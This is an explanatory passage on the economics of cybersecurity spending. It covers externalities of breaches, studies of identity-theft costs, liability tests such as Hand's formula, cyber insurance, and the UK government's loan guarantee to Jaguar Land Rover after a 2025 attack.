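The finance chief counts only the retailer's own $10 million loss when working out whether the login system pays for itself. A breach would also hurt people who have no say in the retailer's budget. Customers would spend hours replacing cards, banks would refund fraudulent payments, and suppliers would lose orders while the website was down. Economists call such costs to outsiders externalities.

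Suppose outsiders would lose a further $10 million. The power curve used earlier still gives a best budget of $432,000, because the retailer doesn't pay for their losses. If the retailer counted the full $20 million, the same formula would give about $694,000.

| New spending | Yearly chance of a breach | Retailer's expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss | Spending plus all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
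| $432,000 | 6.3% | $632,000 | $632,000 | $1,697,000 |
| $694,000 | 4.5% | $447,000 | $447,000 | $1,589,000 |

The extra $262,000 prevents about $370,000 of expected losses a year, but the retailer receives only half of that saving and ends up $77,000 a year worse off. A board that stops at $432,000 is therefore acting in the retailer's financial interest. Even with the larger budget, outsiders face an expected loss of $447,000 a year.

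Conversely, a firm may spend too much on measures that only divert attackers. If a gang gives up on the retailer and attacks another shop instead, the retailer gains but society does not.

### What three large breaches cost the public

In *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) estimated how much identity theft costs its victims. They pooled six rounds of a US government survey from 2008 to 2021, covering 41,091 victims. For each round, they added up the money victims never recovered, the hours they spent sorting out the problem (valued at the average wage), and their legal and medical bills. In 2021 prices, the average cost per victim fell from $1,110 in 2008 to $296 in 2021. They attribute the fall mainly to chip cards and better fraud detection, though a 2016 redesign of the survey may explain part of it.

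They then looked at 19 occasions when breaches exposed at least 10 million records. In the six months starting one or two months after such a breach, there were about 175,000 to 190,000 more victims a month than in the six months before it. Months without a large breach showed no significant rise. For three well-known breaches, they multiplied the rise in victims by the cost per victim to get a short-term cost. They also projected a long-term cost, assuming that criminals keep using stolen records for years.

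| Breach | Settlement | Short-term cost to victims | Projected long-term cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland, 2009 | $107 million | $593 million | $179 billion |
| Target, 2013 | $18.5 million | $306 million | $4.1 billion |
| Equifax, 2017 | Up to $700 million | $264 million | $1.7 billion |

The $179 billion projection for Heartland is not believable. It implies 172 million victims from 130 million stolen records, and it far exceeds the $13 billion that the same researchers estimated for all US identity theft in 2008. The method divides all identity thefts in a month, including those that began with a stolen wallet, by the number of recently leaked records. The early data include few leaked records, so the risk from each one appears extremely high.

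The short-term figure for Heartland is also weak. The survey ran in 2008 and not again until 2012, so the researchers filled the gap by assuming steady growth in the number of victims. Some of the rise after January 2009 may therefore come from that assumption.

The Target figure is more reliable because a survey round followed within months of the breach. The short-term cost to victims was about 17 times Target's $18.5 million settlement with US states. But Target's total expenses from the breach were $292 million, so victims lost about as much as the company did, as in the retailer example. The study does not count what banks lost by refunding customers.

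Equifax, a credit reporting agency, agreed to pay more than the short-term cost. Alkarmi and colleagues suggest that by 2017 criminals already held so much personal data that another breach added less harm. But their method treats all records alike, and Equifax lost Social Security numbers, which are much harder to replace than payment cards.

### Security that customers cannot see

Customers can't see whether the retailer gave multi-factor login to all its staff or only to administrators, so they can't push it towards the larger budget by shopping only at firms with good security. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues (2022), models what happens when customers can't observe a firm's security.

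In one model, firms compete for clients by choosing how much to spend on security and what fee to charge. An attacker chooses how much effort to put in and whether the damage falls on the firm or on its clients. If the attacker's effort is a and the firm's security is s, the attack succeeds with probability a ÷ (a + s).

If clients can't see how much a firm spends on security, the attacker aims all the damage at them. The firm then has no losses of its own to prevent and can't charge more for security that clients can't verify, so it spends nothing and every attack succeeds. If clients can see the spending, they will pay for it, and firms spend the efficient amount. Some attacks may still succeed, because stopping all of them can cost more than it saves.

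Security ratings, which firms in the model can buy, solve only part of the problem. The attacker responds by directing some of the damage at firms, just enough that they protect themselves but do not bother to buy ratings. Suppose an attacker can steal 80% of the value at risk, a unit of security costs 1, and a rating adds 0.25 per unit. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

| What clients can see | Chance that an attack succeeds |
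|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| A rating, if the firm buys one | 65% |
| The firm's actual spending | 37.5% |

Ahnert and colleagues find that a regulator could bring the chance down to the lowest figure either by requiring the efficient level of security or by making firms repay everything their clients lose. The first rule works only if the regulator knows that level, since a minimum that is too high makes firms overspend. The second works only if firms have enough money to pay.

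Real firms do spend money on security, because attackers cannot direct all the damage at clients. The model is more useful for explaining why market pressure is weak than for predicting how much firms will spend.

### Reasonable care

The law already makes some firms pay for harm to others, but usually only if they were careless. In the American case United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm without it, P, multiplied by the size of the harm, L. A precaution is owed when

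B < P × L

This test resembles the formula for the best budget, except that L is the harm to other people. For the retailer's old order server, P × L over five years is again $1 million, because outsiders would lose as much as the retailer. A replacement costs $300,000, so the retailer would fail the test if it kept the old server for those five years. The signed acceptance forms would show that it knew about the danger.

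The test can still lead to a budget that is too small for society. The outsiders' $10 million loss equals the retailer's own, so a court that counted only the outsiders' loss would consider $432,000 enough. It would have to count both losses to reach $694,000.

If a court did set the standard at $694,000, even weak enforcement might be enough to make the retailer comply. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing, so a small increase in spending can remove all its liability. By the earlier formula, the retailer would comply if it otherwise expected to pay more than about an eighth of outsiders' losses.

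It might expect to pay less than that. Nearly 74% of the identity theft victims in the American survey did not know how thieves had obtained their details. *Economic Justice via Public Insurance*, an article in the California Law Review, explains that breaches expose the same details repeatedly, so victims usually can't prove which company's breach harmed them. Some thefts also happen after the company has settled and the compensation fund is empty.

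Regulators don't have to trace each victim's loss in the same way. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole card details from more than 600,000 accounts in three break-ins. In 2015 an appeals court let the case go ahead and described a test that, much like Hand's, weighs the probability and size of harm to consumers against the cost of stronger security. The FTC's complaint listed specific failures, such as missing firewalls and easily guessed passwords, but did not calculate how much Wyndham should have spent.

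Other decisions have pushed the law towards lists of specific measures. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the laboratory LabMD to run a reasonable security programme, because the order did not specify what that involved. The same year Ohio gave firms a legal defence if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

Matching other firms' security spending may not protect a company from liability. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although most of the industry did not supply them. Hand reasoned that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a new device. Similarly, a retailer that spends the average for its industry could be negligent if the whole industry spends too little.

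The budget that is easiest to defend in court can therefore differ from the best one. Suppose the retailer has $100,000 left and can spend it on documenting its compliance with a framework or on practising how to restore its backups. The documents would help its lawyers after a theft of card numbers. The practice might save it far more after a ransomware attack, but would not help it defend a lawsuit over stolen cards. Installing updates and extending multi-factor login should come before either, because they reduce risk and a court can easily check them.

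### Insurance as an outside price on risk

An insurer's price gives the board a second estimate of its residual risk, and the insurer loses money if that estimate is too low. Suppose the retailer has spent $432,000 on security, the CISO puts the remaining chance of a breach at 6.3%, and an insurer offers to pay $4 million after a breach for $350,000 a year. If the insurer expects to spend 60% of its premiums on claims, the price implies a breach chance of about 5%, close to the CISO's figure. If the CISO had instead put the chance at 20%, the expected claim would be $800,000 a year, and the board should ask why the insurer would sell the cover for less than half that.

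A low premium for cyber insurance may reflect the policy's terms rather than a low risk. A policy has a limit, which is the most it will pay, and usually a retention, which is the amount of each loss the customer bears before the insurer pays. It may also set a lower limit for particular costs, such as ransoms, and it lists exclusions, which are losses it will not cover.

Insurers set the price partly from a questionnaire about the firm's controls, and may refuse cover without multi-factor login or tested backups. After a claim, an insurer may also try to cancel the policy if it believes the answers were wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the firm had overstated its use of multi-factor login, and the firm agreed to give up the policy. The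 retailer bought its login system for administrators only, so it would have to be careful not to tell an insurer that the system covered all staff.

Without such requirements, insurance could make outsiders worse off. If the premium did not depend on the retailer's security spending, a $4 million policy would cut its own loss from a breach to $6 million. Its best budget would fall from $432,000 to about $290,000, the chance of a breach would rise to 8.2%, and outsiders' expected loss would grow from $632,000 to $816,000 a year. If the premium rose and fell exactly with the risk, the retailer's best budget would return to $432,000.

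The retailer would still not spend $694,000, because an insurance policy generally pays outsiders only when the retailer is legally liable to them. *Economic Justice via Public Insurance* proposes a public scheme that would pay victims automatically, without proof of fault. Companies would cover these losses in advance through premiums that fall as their security improves. The scheme would need a reliable way to measure security, which private insurers are still working on.

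Insurers also depend on their customers not all having breaches at once. If 1,000 retailers each have an independent 6.3% chance of a $4 million claim, the insurer can expect about 63 claims, costing around $250 million, and will rarely get more than 80. If one flaw in shared software lets attackers into all 1,000, the claims come to $4 billion.

Policies therefore often limit or exclude systemic events, which affect many customers at once. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies, including any that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Accidents can also cause large uninsured losses. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. net.wars' *The Sutton effect* cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion,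 of which insurance covered 10–20%.

### Jaguar Land Rover and the state

An attack in late August 2025 stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which classifies cyber incidents by their economic effect, estimated the total UK loss at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. It counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, most of which the attackers had not attacked directly. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one took out a personally backed loan.

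The centre's assumptions imply that lost output cost JLR about £1.2 billion. JLR (2025) reported £196 million in repairs and other direct costs for July to September, and JLR (2026) reported another £64 million for the following quarter. Subtracting these sums from the centre's total leaves roughly £400 million for suppliers, dealers and other outsiders. This split is rough because the centre based its estimate on a model in October, before production had fully recovered.

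JLR reportedly had no cyber insurance (OODA Loop, *Cyberattack on JLR Prompts £1.5 Billion UK Government Intervention*). Even a large policy would probably have covered only part of its loss, and would not automatically have paid suppliers for cancelled orders.

On 28 September the UK government announced that it would guarantee a bank loan of up to £1.5 billion to Jaguar Land Rover. This was the first known case of the government giving financial help to a private company in direct response to a cyberattack, according to Computing's *Government issues £1.5bn loan guarantee to JLR after cyberattack halts production*. UK Export Finance, which provided the guarantee, typically covers up to 80% of a lender's risk on such loans (UK Government's *Government backs Jaguar Land Rover with £1.5 billion loan guarantee*).

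The decision resembled the retailer's risk acceptance procedure on a much larger scale. GTR's *Jaguar Land Rover cover went beyond UK Export Finance risk limits* quotes letters between Tim Reid, the agency's chief executive, and Peter Kyle, the business secretary. Reid thought the risk of lending to JLR acceptable and expected a fair premium for it. But he wrote that so much exposure to one company fell outside the agency's normal criteria, and asked for a written instruction. Kyle accepted that the guarantee exceeded the agency's "normal risk appetite" and gave the instruction, citing 34,000 jobs at JLR and 120,000 among its suppliers.

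The state has taken on a risk but has not paid for the breach. JLR had still not drawn the loan on 30 June 2026 (JLR, 2026). If it borrows the money, it must repay it, and taxpayers lose only if it can't.

Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, warned that companies might now see no need to buy insurance or invest in security (RUSI's *‘Moral hazard’ warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025)). Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. The JLR guarantee is a mild example, because the company still lost £559 million after tax in the quarter of the attack, and the state refunded none of it. The danger is greater for a firm that might otherwise go bankrupt and is too important for the state to let fail, because it could save on security every year and rely on a rescue. The government could reduce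 that temptation by announcing in advance that it will help only firms that meet a minimum security standard.

### A legal minimum and the cost of paperwork

A legal minimum for security applies before a breach and doesn't depend on victims proving where their data leaked. It also binds firms that could never pay for the damage they cause. The main objection is that firms will spend their security budgets on proving that they comply.

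Experience with American breach-notification laws supports the objection. Companies must often satisfy several overlapping state and federal laws, and sending notices took up 8% of the cost of responding to a breach in 2022, up from 4% in 2018, according to *Economic Justice via Public Insurance*. Few victims act on the notices. Near the end of the sign-up period, only 2% of Equifax's victims had accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. Ahnert and colleagues cite research by Filippo Curti and others which found that notification laws did not improve security, and which favoured minimum standards instead. The weak results of notification laws are therefore not evidence against requiring firms to take security measures such as installing updates.

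Suppose a legal minimum makes the retailer raise its new spending from $432,000 to $694,000. If all $694,000 goes on protection, society gains about $108,000 a year. If more than about 14% of it, or $97,000, goes on paperwork that does not reduce risk, society would be better off without the law.

The result is very different if the retailer starts from the $50,000 increase it got in its budget round. The chance of a breach is then 16%, and spending plus everyone's expected losses total $3.25 million a year. If the law raised new spending to $694,000 and 30% of that went on paperwork, the total would still fall to about $1.86 million.

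A legal minimum therefore does most good at firms that spend far too little, and can do harm at firms that already spend sensibly. This is a reason to prefer a short list of requirements like Cyber Essentials to a long standard meant to bring every firm to the ideal budget. Firms above the minimum would still spend too little to protect outsiders fully, but making them pay for more of the harm they cause would address that without lengthening the list.
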